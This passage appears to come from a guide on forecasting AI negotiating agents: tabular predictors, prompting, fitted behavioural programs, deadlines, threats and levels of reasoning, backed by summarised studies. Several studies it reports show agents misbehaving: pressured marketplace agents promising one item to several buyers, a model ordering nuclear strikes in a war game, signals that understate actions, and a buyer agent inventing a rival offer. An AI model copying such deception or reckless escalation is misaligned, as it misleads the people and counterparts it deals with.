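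The identity marker shows which agent made each decision. If this seller refuses offers that most agents accept, the marker lets the predictor treat the seller's rows differently from other agents' rows. The marker helps only if the table contains at least one of the seller's earlier games.

The last step uses TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables. It takes rows with known outcomes and a new row, and predicts the new row's outcome without retraining. Here, the known rows were up to 3,000 tournament decisions plus all the decisions in the counterpart's earlier games.

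### How accurate the predictions were

For acceptance, the researchers measured AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random accepted offer above a random rejected one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They compared the method with the same table without hidden states, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the current game and the counterpart's earlier ones and made the prediction itself. With 16 earlier games, the scores were:

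| Predictor | Bargaining | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Table with hidden states, best version | 0.831 | 0.852 |
| Table without hidden states | 0.791 | 0.803 |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.770 | 0.785 |

The reported standard errors of about 0.01 are probably too small, because the calculation counts each agent five times, once for each random choice of earlier games, and treats successive versions of a team's agent as unrelated. But using the hidden states improved on the baseline in both games with all three small models tested, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

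Earlier games helped much more in bargaining than in negotiation. With no earlier games, the best bargaining version scored 0.67, so 16 games added about 16 points. In negotiation, one version scored 0.81 without any and gained four points from 16 games. One reason may be that three of the eight negotiation set-ups lasted a single round, where an agent should accept any price better than walking away. A predictor can expect that without having seen the agent play before.

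For the size of the next offer, they used *R*², which compares a predictor's squared errors with those of always guessing the average. A perfect predictor scores 1, one no better than the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. These are medians across agents:

| Predictor | Bargaining, 0 games | Bargaining, 16 games | Negotiation, 0 games | Negotiation, 16 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
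| Table with hidden states | About 0.5 | 0.67–0.68 | 0.54–0.56 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Table without hidden states | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.8 | −0.3 | −8.0 | 0.51 |

Hidden states improved offer forecasts in bargaining but not in negotiation, where earlier prices already predicted the next one well. In bargaining over $10,000, adding hidden states reduced the typical error from $552 to $473 with 16 earlier games. If errors scale with the sum at stake, hidden states would reduce the error on the laptop's $150 surplus only from about $8 to $7.

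### Which information matters

Shapira and colleagues then removed one part of the row at a time. These are the AUCs for acceptance with 16 earlier games and Gemma as the Observer:

| Information | Bargaining | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.831 | 0.826 |
| Without hidden state | 0.791 | 0.803 |
| Without dialogue numbers | 0.833 | 0.815 |
| Without identity marker | 0.779 | 0.817 |
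| Without game state | 0.778 | 0.615 |
| Hidden state and marker only | 0.783 | 0.604 |
| Dialogue numbers and marker only | 0.583 | 0.621 |

The game state matters most, especially in negotiation. When it is missing in bargaining, the hidden state makes up for much of it, because the Observer also reads the offers. The marker adds five points in bargaining and almost nothing in negotiation, which fits the finding that earlier games help less in negotiation.

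The dialogue numbers add little, but words may still matter. Five numbers can't capture much of a message, and these cover only the current round, whereas the Observer reads the whole conversation.

A separate test suggests that hidden states help less in negotiation than the main comparison implies. TabPFN scored 0.827 using only the game-state columns, without the dialogue or the marker, which beats the baseline's 0.803 with more information. Compared with this simpler table, Gemma's hidden states improved the score by only about one point, and those of Qwen3-1.7B, another of the small models, by about four. A plain table of offers is therefore a sensible first thing to try when building a predictor for price negotiations.

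### Why prompting did worse

Gemini 2.5 Flash had far less data than the tabular predictor. It received only the current game and the counterpart's earlier ones, with no tournament decisions. With no earlier games, its AUC in negotiation was 0.49, no better than guessing. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026), which presents an entry in a later GLEE competition, notes that play concentrates near even splits and fair prices. A tabular predictor can learn this kind of regularity from past decisions, but a prompted model must have already learned it.

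Language models are particularly weak at numerical forecasts. Shapira and colleagues argue that generating a number as text is a poor way to make calibrated estimates. A model can produce a price that looks sensible in the conversation but is far from what the agent it is predicting usually asks. Since *R*² squares the errors, a few very bad forecasts can also pull the score far below zero.

A language model's answer may also leave out information that the model has extracted from the text. In bargaining, predictions based only on the Observer's own probability of acceptance had an AUC of 0.585, compared with 0.701 for predictions based on its hidden state alone. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found a similar gap in card games, hidden-identity games and simple repeated games. They trained simple statistical programs to read facts such as an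 opponent's card or strategy from three models' internal numbers. In four of five tasks, these programs were more accurate than the models' own answers.

That advantage could come from training if the programs had learned to work out the answers themselves. Sobotka and colleagues therefore trained similar programs on the raw game information. These did nearly as well at estimating how often an opponent chose each move, which requires little more than counting. But they stayed near chance at identifying an opponent's type and the equilibrium, so the language model must have computed part of those answers.

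The prompted model also had its reasoning mode switched off. In a small trial with five agents per game, the researchers switched it on:

| Game and earlier games | Prompted, no reasoning | Prompted, with reasoning | Table with hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, 0 | 0.628 | 0.656 | 0.672 |
| Bargaining, 8 | 0.792 | 0.860 | 0.857 |
| Bargaining, 16 | 0.733 | 0.806 | 0.881 |
| Negotiation, 0 | 0.492 | 0.700 | 0.623 |
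| Negotiation, 8 | 0.645 | 0.636 | 0.771 |
| Negotiation, 16 | 0.720 | 0.642 | 0.750 |

Reasoning helped in bargaining, and in negotiation when there were no earlier games. The individual figures are unreliable because there were so few agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash is far behind the best models of late 2026, which may do considerably better. The six-point gap in the main bargaining test comes from one model with reasoning off, so it may not apply to prompting in general. Results also vary between models. When Sohail and colleagues had models predict an opponent's choice before acting, GPT-4.1 did better than chance and DeepSeek did not.

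### Tests with newer models

Trained forecasters still did much better than newer prompted models in a test outside bargaining. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) trained forecasters to predict how likely a reasoning model was to repeat its answer if asked again, and how much the answer depended on each part of the question. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were prompted to predict the same things by reading the model's reasoning.

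When predicting Qwen3.5-2B, the trained forecaster had a rank correlation of 0.74 for repeated answers, compared with 0.22 for GPT-5.4 and 0.27 for Claude. For the parts of the question, its rank correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.42 for GPT-5.4 and 0.52 for Claude. The trained forecaster also used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

A buyer's agent would struggle to do the same, because a seller's agent doesn't reveal its underlying model or its private reasoning. Each forecaster started as a copy of the model it was predicting and read that model's reasoning. In tests on another model, removing the reasoning lowered the correlation for repeated answers from 0.57 to 0.32. The forecasters also transferred poorly to new kinds of question. On a dataset they had not trained on, their correlations for repeated answers were between 0.005 and 0.24 before extra training. A strong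 prompted model may therefore be the better choice when the new situation is very different from the training data.

GLEE now hosts a live competition. In *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 298,357 games from it and tested whether information about an opponent's behaviour helped their agents. Scores rose by 2.5 percentile points in bargaining and 1.9 in negotiation, but both confidence intervals included zero. They did not measure how accurate next-move forecasts were, so the results don't show whether newer predictors are better.

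### Predicting unseen actions from beliefs

A table of past decisions is less useful when the counterpart faces a new choice. Smolin and Wilder tested whether an estimate of what a model believes can help predict its decision in such cases. They represented a model's belief about a yes-or-no question as one hidden number, *z*, between 0 and 1. They inferred *z* from the model's answers to some prompts and used *z* to predict its answers to other prompts.

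For decisions with a stated threshold *t*, their formula is:

logit(probability of acting) = *a* + *b* × (logit(*z*) − logit(*t*))

logit(*x*) is the natural logarithm of *x* / (1 − *x*). The number *b* measures how closely the model's choices follow its belief, and *a* accounts for the model's general tendency to act or not.

Suppose the laptop's seller can take $700 now or hold out for $750, and will get nothing if the buyer refuses. Its limit is $650, so it gains $50 by accepting and $100 if holding out works. It should therefore hold out if it thinks the chance of success is above 50%. If it puts that chance at 70%, *a* is 0 and *b* is 3, it will hold out with 93% probability. If *b* is 1 instead, the probability is 70%, so the same belief gives a much weaker prediction.

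Capable models behaved more like the seller with the higher *b*. Predictions for them stayed accurate even when both the subject and the way of posing the decision were new, but predictions for weaker models became much less accurate. The weaker models also changed their decisions when the researchers presented the same choice as a bet instead of a probability threshold, an effect that largely disappeared in the strongest models.

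For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of a belief inferred from all the other answers. Asking a copy of the seller's model what it believes could therefore efficiently predict several possible actions at once.

But a copy's reasoning may lead it to a different belief. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for probabilities after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from the line of reasoning. Decisions were also easier to predict from beliefs stated after the same reasoning than from beliefs stated after different reasoning. A buyer should therefore run the copy several times and treat the spread of answers as part of the uncertainty.

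The method has been tested only on single decisions that depend on a yes-or-no question. A negotiation involves several unknowns at once, and each offer can change what both sides believe.

### Fitting a behavioural program

A buyer that wants a predictor it can read can use a fitted behavioural program, which describes the counterpart with explicit rules such as "refuse anything below $720 until round 8, then accept anything above $660."

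Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, introduced ROTE, which has a language model write many short programs that might explain an agent's behaviour, then weights them by how well they fit its past actions. ROTE gives each program's predicted action a high probability, say 90%, and splits the rest among the other actions. Suppose a seller has two possible replies each time. If one program correctly predicts all of the seller's last five replies and another predicts three, the odds favouring the first program over the second rise 81-fold. Shorter programs start with a higher probability, which discourages rules that merely memorise the past.

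After observing about 20 steps, ROTE predicted the actions of scripted agents in a grid world better than direct prompting did. It also did better with language-model agents doing chores in a simulated home. The prompted models had at most 16 billion parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence about today's best models. Neither test involved bargaining. The hackathon agents made about three accept-or-refuse decisions per bargaining game, so observing 20 decisions would take about seven games.

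Simpler programs can need even less computation. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) used the logs of agents that use software tools to build small diagrams showing which step follows which. To predict the next step, they count how often each step followed the current one, adding one to every count so that no step has zero probability. Suppose a seller's agent responded to ten refusals by lowering its price seven times, repeating it twice and walking away once. The predicted probability that it lowers its price after the next refusal is (7 + 1) / (10 + 3), or 62%. Such a diagram takes less than a second to build, but it would not record how large each price cut was.

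One diagram covered every step taken by agents running on four different language models. Cho and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the scaffold shapes behaviour more than the model does. The evidence is weaker than it sounds because the measure reflects only whether one step can follow another, not how often it does. Two sellers could take the same steps and still concede at very different rates.

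Other fitted models separate what an agent wants from how it makes mistakes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimated how much agents cared about their own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and the environment. It also estimated habits such as looking only one step ahead or repeating the last action. A model fitted in one social dilemma helped predict choices in others. Preferences measured with standard tests from behavioural economics did not predict those choices consistently, so observing an agent play a related game may be more useful than testing its preferences separately.

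### Choosing a method

| | Prompting | Trained predictor | Fitted program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | None, though earlier games can help | Thousands of decisions by other agents, plus a few by the counterpart | About 20 steps for simple rules, far more for complex ones |
| Cost | A model call for each prediction | High at first, then low | Some work at first, then almost none |
| Explanation | Easy to read, but may not be the real reason | Little | Rules that a person can check |
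| Main weakness | Numerical forecasts | Games unlike the training data | Behaviour that the rules don't cover |

**For a single purchase**, prompting a strong recent model with reasoning on is usually the sensible choice. The trial with reasoning cost about $31 for 4,010 predictions, or less than one cent each, so even a small improvement in the laptop's price would cover the cost. The buyer should rely more on the prediction of whether the seller will accept than on the exact forecast of the next price.

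**A marketplace or a company with many negotiations** has more reason to use a trained predictor, because it can collect the data once and use it for every new counterpart. It can start with the public GLEE data, which contains 80,100 games and 587,000 decisions according to *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026). It should gradually replace this data with its own records, since the GLEE models are old and real sellers may behave differently. The training data should also include agents that run on fixed rules. For example, the entry in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* chose its moves by rule and wrote its messages from templates.

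A fitted program is easier to defend if someone has to approve or audit the predictions. It also suits an agent that comes back hundreds of times and seems to follow a stable routine. Wang and colleagues' program search used 90,000 choices per model, so a handful of negotiations will support only simple rules.

A buyer can also combine the methods, for example by giving a prompted language model the trained predictor's estimate and asking whether the latest message should change it. If the seller has just written that another buyer is on the way, the table may contain no similar case, but the language model can still take the message's meaning into account.

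## Predicting behaviour under deadlines and threats

A predictor learns mostly from moves a counterpart made while it could still wait for a better offer. A deadline or a threat changes what the counterpart gains and loses by refusing, so it may suddenly act differently even if its preferences stay the same. Its earlier moves are then a poor guide to what it will do, often when the deal is being decided.

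### How pressure changes a choice

Suppose the laptop's seller has a limit of $650 and receives an offer of $680 in round 5 of 10. Accepting gains $30. If the seller's agent thinks it has an 80% chance of getting $720 later, waiting is worth 0.8 × $70 = $56 on average, so it refuses. In round 10, the last round, refusing gains nothing, so the agent should accept $680, or even $651. A predictor trained on the first nine rounds would have only refusals of such offers to learn from, and could wrongly predict another.

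Deadlines affect the timing of people's agreements in much the same way. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) cites bargaining experiments going back to the 1980s, including work by Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker, in which concessions grew and agreements clustered as time ran out.

A looming loss can have the opposite effect, because it makes gambles attractive. Suppose the owner has told the agent that any price below $700 counts as a failure. If the buyer is offering $690 with an hour left, accepting means certain failure. Refusing leaves a small chance that the buyer will pay more or that another buyer will appear, so the agent may turn down a price $40 above the owner's real limit. To predict how the agent will respond to a deadline, the buyer needs to know what the agent stands to lose as well as how much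 time it has.

*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) gives a working definition of a threat for sorting agents' messages. In a threat, the sender tells the other side that it will make their bargaining situation worse unless they change. Mentioning that the talks might fail counts as a threat only if the sender uses the possibility to press for a concession.

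A threat works only if the other side believes it. Suppose the buyer's agent writes, "$670, or I buy elsewhere." The seller's agent gains $20 by giving in. If it refuses, they might settle at $720 if the buyer was bluffing, for a gain of $70, but the seller gets nothing if the buyer meant it. Giving in is better only if the seller's agent thinks the chance that the buyer means it is above about 71%.

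The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a party needs more than strength to make a threat credible. It also has to show resolve and limit its own later options so that backing down is difficult. A scaffold can limit an agent's options very effectively, for example with code that always rejects prices below $760. But a buyer who can't see the code can't distinguish it from a message that merely claims such a rule exists. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) makes a similar point about promises, which it treats as "cheap talk", partly because people can start and stop agents at will and the agents may have no lasting reputation. An agent that will soon stop existing also has little reason to carry out a threat if doing so would lose it a sale.

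### Deadlines in commercial negotiations

Sehgal and colleagues tested whether language models respond to deadlines as people do. Two copies of a model played a hiring manager and a job candidate, who had four, five or six minutes to agree on terms such as salary, signing bonus and start date. Each message used up time at 150 words per minute, roughly the speed of speech. In one condition, the agents learned the time limit only at the start. In the other, every message they received also showed the seconds remaining. These are the shares of negotiations that ended in a deal:

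| Model | Time limit given once | Time left shown every turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45% | 72% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12% | 27% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 31% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0% | 3% |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest had trouble when the limit was set in minutes, but it reached a deal at least 98% of the time when the limit was five to nine turns. Showing the time left barely changed its offers, but the share of offers accepted rose from 0.6% to 4.5%. For an agent like this, a visible countdown should change the forecast of acceptance much more than the forecast of the next offer.

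A line in each message urging the agents to act with urgency, without giving a time, led to even more deals than the countdown did. In a later batch of tests, telling the model to work out the remaining time raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's deal rate from 2% to 36% but slightly lowered GPT-5-mini's. Long reasoning could also use up the time. Qwen3-8B with reasoning on took very few turns before time ran out.

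An agent's behaviour at a clock deadline therefore depends heavily on what its scaffold puts in the prompt. The same seller's agent might hurry to agree when it sees a countdown and let the deadline pass when it doesn't. Newer models may keep better track of time, and the experiment included no human negotiators for comparison. Even so, a buyer shouldn't assume that an agent knows about a deadline just because its owner does.

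Pressure can also make an agent's acceptance less reliable. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated second-hand marketplaces with 100 agents each and put 20 of the agents under pressure for a week by requiring at least three sales within five days and two purchases within three days. Across all runs, these agents committed to 1,921 deals, compared with 1,457 under ordinary instructions. They also tried to promise one item to several buyers 107 times, up from 71, and these attempts increased with all five models tested.

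More trading explains part of this increase, since deals rose by about a third and double promises by about half. The instructions combined sales targets with deadlines, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Even so, a buyer who correctly predicts that a hurried seller will accept $700 should also estimate how likely the laptop is to still be available.

### How agents respond to threats

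Some language models have reacted to threats in ways that a calculation of gains and losses wouldn't predict. For *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the person an agent acts for. In one, a dishonest company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or face damaging rumours.

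In early trials by Oesterheld and colleagues, some models never gave in to threats. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers suggest that pointless threats are rare in training text, so a model may treat any threat someone bothers to make as one that matters to its target. They had to rewrite their prompts to get more varied and sensible responses. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so these reactions are mostly of historical interest.

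An owner may also deliberately change how its agent responds to threats. Oesterheld and colleagues study a method that gives the agent a "surrogate goal", such as preventing others from burning their own money. The agent then treats a threat to burn $100 as seriously as a threat to spend $100 on hostile advertising. It may still give in, but if it refuses and the other side burns the money, the owner suffers no harm. A predictor that judged the threat by the harm to the owner would wrongly expect the agent to ignore a threat to burn money.

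They found that a scaffold could produce this behaviour far more precisely than a simple prompt. The scaffold checks whether a message contains such a threat. If it does, the scaffold translates the threat into an ordinary one and asks the model to respond to the translation. The agent's replies to ordinary offers would not reveal that the scaffold works this way.

### Forecasts in simulated nuclear crises

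*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested forecasts under much greater pressure, although in fictional wars rather than markets. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 two-player games totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next action. It then chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, picking from 30 actions described in words. Payne scored these actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. All-out conventional war scored 100, and the first use of a nuclear weapon scored 450. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright.

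| Forecaster | Average error | Bias | Within 50 points | At least 200 too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

A positive bias means opponents were more aggressive than the model predicted. The average errors are hard to interpret because the scale is uneven. An error of 85 points covers most of the range of conventional action but is less than a single step in much of the nuclear range. A comparison with a very simple forecast, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last action, would also help.

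Payne's main text presents the average forecast errors as results for games without a deadline, but the appendix gives the same figures for the whole tournament. The appendix is probably right, because it reports about 650 forecasts, which matches two per turn over the tournament's 329 turns. That leaves no separate error figure for games with a deadline.

The results of the games did change sharply under deadlines. These are the wins and losses, leaving out games between copies of one model:

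| Model | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most. Without a deadline, the median of its most aggressive action per game was 175, which corresponds to moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, the median was 900. In one game, two sides competed for mineral rights, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would win everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. When the loser gets nothing, an agent that is already losing risks little by gambling, because a heavy defeat is no worse than a narrow one.

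Three forecasts by GPT-5.2's opponents failed badly:

| Scenario and turn | Forecast | GPT-5.2's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Military standoff, turn 11 of 12 | Claude: a nuclear demonstration (250) | A threat to strike major cities (850) |
| Threat to the regime, turn 19 of 20 | Gemini: all-out conventional war (100) | Several tactical nuclear strikes (725) |
| Fear of a first strike, turn 5 of 15 | Gemini: a nuclear threat (350) | A final warning before a strategic strike (950) |

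In two of these cases, the forecaster had noted the danger but still predicted something much milder than what happened. Claude, close to winning the standoff, wrote that GPT-5.2 seemed reluctant to use nuclear weapons but that "desperation may override those constraints." In the first-strike game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms "may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike."

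Payne treats this as a failure to turn good intelligence into a good prediction. That may be right, but the form of the forecast could also be to blame. The models had to name one action and rate their confidence as high, medium or low. If Claude had thought that an extreme escalation had a 30% chance, a demonstration could still have been its single best guess, and it could not have reported the 30% risk. These examples also stand out because they ended badly. There may have been many other turns when a model noted the same danger and nothing happened.

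### Whether deadlines caused the change

Payne didn't run the same scenarios with and without a deadline. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts of power between states. The prompt for one deadline game said that the side striking first would probably survive, and the prompt for another said that "all options must be considered" to save the regime. Payne acknowledges that this makes it impossible to fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's.

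The first-strike scenario is especially weak evidence about deadlines. Two of the tournament's three all-out nuclear wars occurred there, on turns 4 and 5 of 15, well before the deadline. The contest for mineral rights is better evidence, because its prompt didn't encourage nuclear use. GPT-5.2 won both of its games in that scenario, reaching 450 in one and 725 in the other. Payne also mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 tended to hold back. Those rounds come closest to the comparison we want, but Payne describes them only briefly.

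The number of games is also small, and GPT-5.2 faced a different mix of opponents in each format. Three of its four open-ended games against other models were against Claude, the strongest player overall, compared with three of its eight deadline games. Against Claude alone, the reversal is still complete, with GPT-5.2 losing all three open-ended games and winning all three deadline games. If deadlines made no difference, three wins and three losses would divide this way by chance one time in twenty.

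Random accidents also complicate the results. Any nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of moving one to three steps up the scale, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident. Three cases reached all-out nuclear war, which is 1,000 on the scale. Gemini chose it once. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose 725 and 950, and accidents raised both to 1,000. Payne explains this in the main text, but several footnotes present all-out war as GPT-5.2's own choice.

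The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that accidents could only make actions more aggressive, and that Payne still cites the results as evidence that GPT-5.2 was willing to wage all-out war. The objection is sound on that point, but Gemini's forecasts were still wrong, because the actions GPT-5.2 chose, before any accident, were already at least 600 points above what Gemini expected.

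The 46 accidents among roughly 650 actions also made every player look less predictable than it was. The prompts invited models to consider revealing an accident, but none told its opponent about one, and opponents took the accidents as deliberate. Something similar could happen in a market if a faulty scaffold sends the wrong price and the other side reads it as a change of strategy.

The simulation is weaker evidence on whether threats work. Opponents de-escalated after 77 of 285 conditional threats, or 27%. We can't tell whether the threats had any effect without knowing how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, perhaps partly because the game rewards the more aggressive side with territory. Sellers routinely make concessions, so we shouldn't apply the rates from these games to a laptop sale.

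A more modest lesson carries over. GPT-5.2 showed restraint in one set of situations, but its opponents would have been wrong to expect the same restraint in another, where the stakes were higher and there was less time.

### Different beliefs behind the same record

GPT-5.2's behaviour in open-ended games is consistent with an agent that always avoids escalation, but also with one that avoids it only until defeat is certain. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out mathematically how far past behaviour can narrow down such possibilities.

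Their main results assume that the agent always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff according to its internal model of how the world works. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every action in the environment where the observer has watched it. In that environment, the observer sees the circumstances, actions and payoffs, including some cases of every action. The observer then tries to predict what the agent will do once the environment changes.

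An example from a marketplace shows the difficulty. A seller's agent can hold firm on price or concede, and its payoff runs from 0 to 1:

| Buyers | Share of buyers | Payoff from holding firm | Payoff from conceding |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a hurry | 40% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Not in a hurry | 60% | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A selling agent holds firm with buyers who are in a hurry and concedes to the rest. The marketplace then gives every buyer one hour to complete a purchase, so all of them are in a hurry.

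The agent may believe that hurry itself makes buyers accept high prices. It then expects to earn 0.9 from holding firm with any buyer, so it holds firm. Or it may believe that the hurried buyers in the old marketplace paid more because they were spending their employers' money. A new time limit doesn't change whose money people are spending, so the agent expects holding firm to earn 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42 on average. That is less than the 0.5 from conceding, so it concedes. Both beliefs fit everything that happened in the old marketplace, and watching the agent there for longer wouldn't reveal which one it holds.

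Bellot and colleagues give a medical example with the same structure. An AI has learned exactly how well two treatments work, and then another drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at one level. Under one internal model that fits all the data, the first treatment would now help 20% of patients and the second 80%. Under another, the figures are 80% and 40%.

Past behaviour can still sometimes rule an action out, but it can't rule out conceding in the marketplace. The record shows that holding firm earns 0.9 and conceding earns 0.5 from the 40% of buyers who were already in a hurry. The agent could expect anything from 0 to 1 from the other 60% under the new rule. It might therefore value holding firm at as little as 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and conceding at as much as 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.8, in which case it would prefer to concede.

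Past records can support firmer predictions when the new condition was more common in them. If 80% of past buyers had been in a hurry, the two numbers would be 0.72 and 0.60. Holding firm would then be better whatever the agent believed about the remaining buyers, so the prediction would be certain. In this example, the prediction becomes certain once about 71% of past buyers were in a hurry.

Two further results matter for deadlines. Watching an agent in several environments can narrow the possibilities more than watching it in one. But if the agent learns only that something has changed, and neither side knows how, its past behaviour doesn't rule anything out.

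These limits concern certainty, so an action that the record can't rule out may still be unlikely. A predictor that has seen many similar agents can estimate how likely each explanation is. But the assumptions make prediction easier than it is in practice, because a real agent may misjudge the effects of its actions or fail to choose the best one. When Bellot and colleagues relaxed the assumptions, they could rule out less.

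### Making a forecast under pressure

The most useful evidence is how the counterpart has acted under pressure before, such as in final rounds, in reply to ultimatums, or when it had a sales target to meet. If the buyer's side can run its own trials, it should include these conditions. *TERMS-Bench* has a suitable design because it varies how urgently the simulated counterpart needs a deal while keeping both sides' price limits fixed. Asking a copy of the model how it would behave under pressure is less reliable, because models predict their own behaviour poorly.

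Trials should test limits on rounds separately from limits on time, since a model can handle one well and ignore the other. In a real negotiation, the buyer's agent could also state the time remaining in its messages. It isn't clear how well this would work, because Sehgal and colleagues showed the countdown to both sides, and a seller's agent may not trust a deadline that the buyer announces.

As a deadline approaches, the forecast should also become less certain. Suppose the seller's agent has refused offers of about $690 in eight rounds, and the last round is next. If the agent follows a fixed rule against selling below $720, the chance that it accepts $690 is perhaps 5%. If it is holding out only until the last round, the chance is perhaps 90%. Both kinds of agent would have refused all eight times, so the refusals don't distinguish them. If the two seemed equally likely at the start,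 the forecast for the last round should be about 48%. A simple count of past replies, with one added to each outcome, would give 10%.

If the buyer knew that the same agent had given way in the last round of one earlier negotiation, the forecast would rise to about 86%. The buyer would learn more from that one observation than from all eight refusals.

A record of an agent's restraint should include the conditions under which the agent showed it. "Refuses $690 while at least two rounds remain" is a safer entry in a counterpart model than "refuses $690." The same applies to honesty. In Payne's games, Claude's actions matched its public signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but went further than its signals 70% of the time at middle levels. An agent that has kept its word about small things, such as when it will reply, may break it when the whole sale is at stake.

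## When the counterpart is predicting you

A seller's agent may hold its price at $740 because it predicts that the buyer's agent will give in at the deadline. To predict how long the price will hold, the buyer's agent has to estimate what its counterpart expects it to do. That expectation may depend on what the seller's agent thinks the buyer's agent expects. This reasoning could continue indefinitely, but real agents stop after a few steps, so the buyer's agent also has to estimate where the seller's agent stops.

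### Reasoning in levels

Level-k reasoning classifies players by how many steps they reason about the other players. A level-0 player ignores the others and chooses at random or by habit. A level-1 player makes the best response to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best response to level 1, and so on. In Kim's game of guessing two thirds of the average, players at levels 0 to 3 guess 50, 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8 on average.

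Reasoning further doesn't always help. In a game where only the guess closest to two-thirds of the average earns anything, if nearly everyone in a large group is at level 1, the average is about 33.3 and the winning number is about 22.2, so a level-2 player wins. A level-3 player misses by about 7.4 and earns nothing, just like the level-1 players, who miss by about 11.1.

The same can happen between two bargainers. Suppose the buyer's agent writes that it has found a similar laptop for $690. A level-0 buyer writes this only if it is true. A level-1 seller believes the message and lowers its price. A level-2 buyer expects that and invents the other laptop, and a level-3 seller ignores the message. A level-3 seller facing a level-0 buyer therefore ignores a true statement and loses the sale, while a level-1 seller facing a level-2 buyer lowers its price because of a false one. The seller's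 agent does best when it reasons exactly one step further than the buyer's agent.

Most groups contain players at several levels. In the "cognitive hierarchy" version of the theory, each player thinks the others are spread over all the levels below its own. A level-2 player who thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1 expects an average of 40, and guesses 26.7 instead of 22.2.

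Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, fitted a model of this kind, with an allowance for random errors, to language models' choices in 13 games. Each model played each game 30 times. These are the estimated average depths for three of the strongest models in three of the games:

| Model | Competitive game | Coordination game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
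| GPT-o3-mini | 1.3 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 2.7 |

A model with a fixed depth of reasoning would score about the same in every game, and none of these models did. But the scores reflect preferences as well as depth. In a prisoner's dilemma, every player at level 1 or above defects, so an agent that cooperates because it values cooperation scores near zero, just like one that chooses at random. GPT-o1's score of 0.1 therefore doesn't show that it reasoned badly.

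These models are now old, and so are the ones that Lu's *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* placed between levels 0 and 1 in the guessing game, below people. The newer models Kim tested guessed at higher levels, and the level depended on whether they thought they faced people or other AIs. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both guessed at about level 2 against people. Against other AIs, Claude guessed at about level 4 and GPT-5 chose the equilibrium.

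*LLMs as Strategic Agents* (2025) likewise reports that models limit their own depth of reasoning when nobody sets it for them, and that they predict different behavior from human and artificial opponents. In more complex games, the models replaced step-by-step reasoning with stable rules of thumb that differed between models. In a complicated negotiation, identifying the counterpart's rule may therefore be more useful than estimating its depth of reasoning.

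### Why both sides can't predict perfectly

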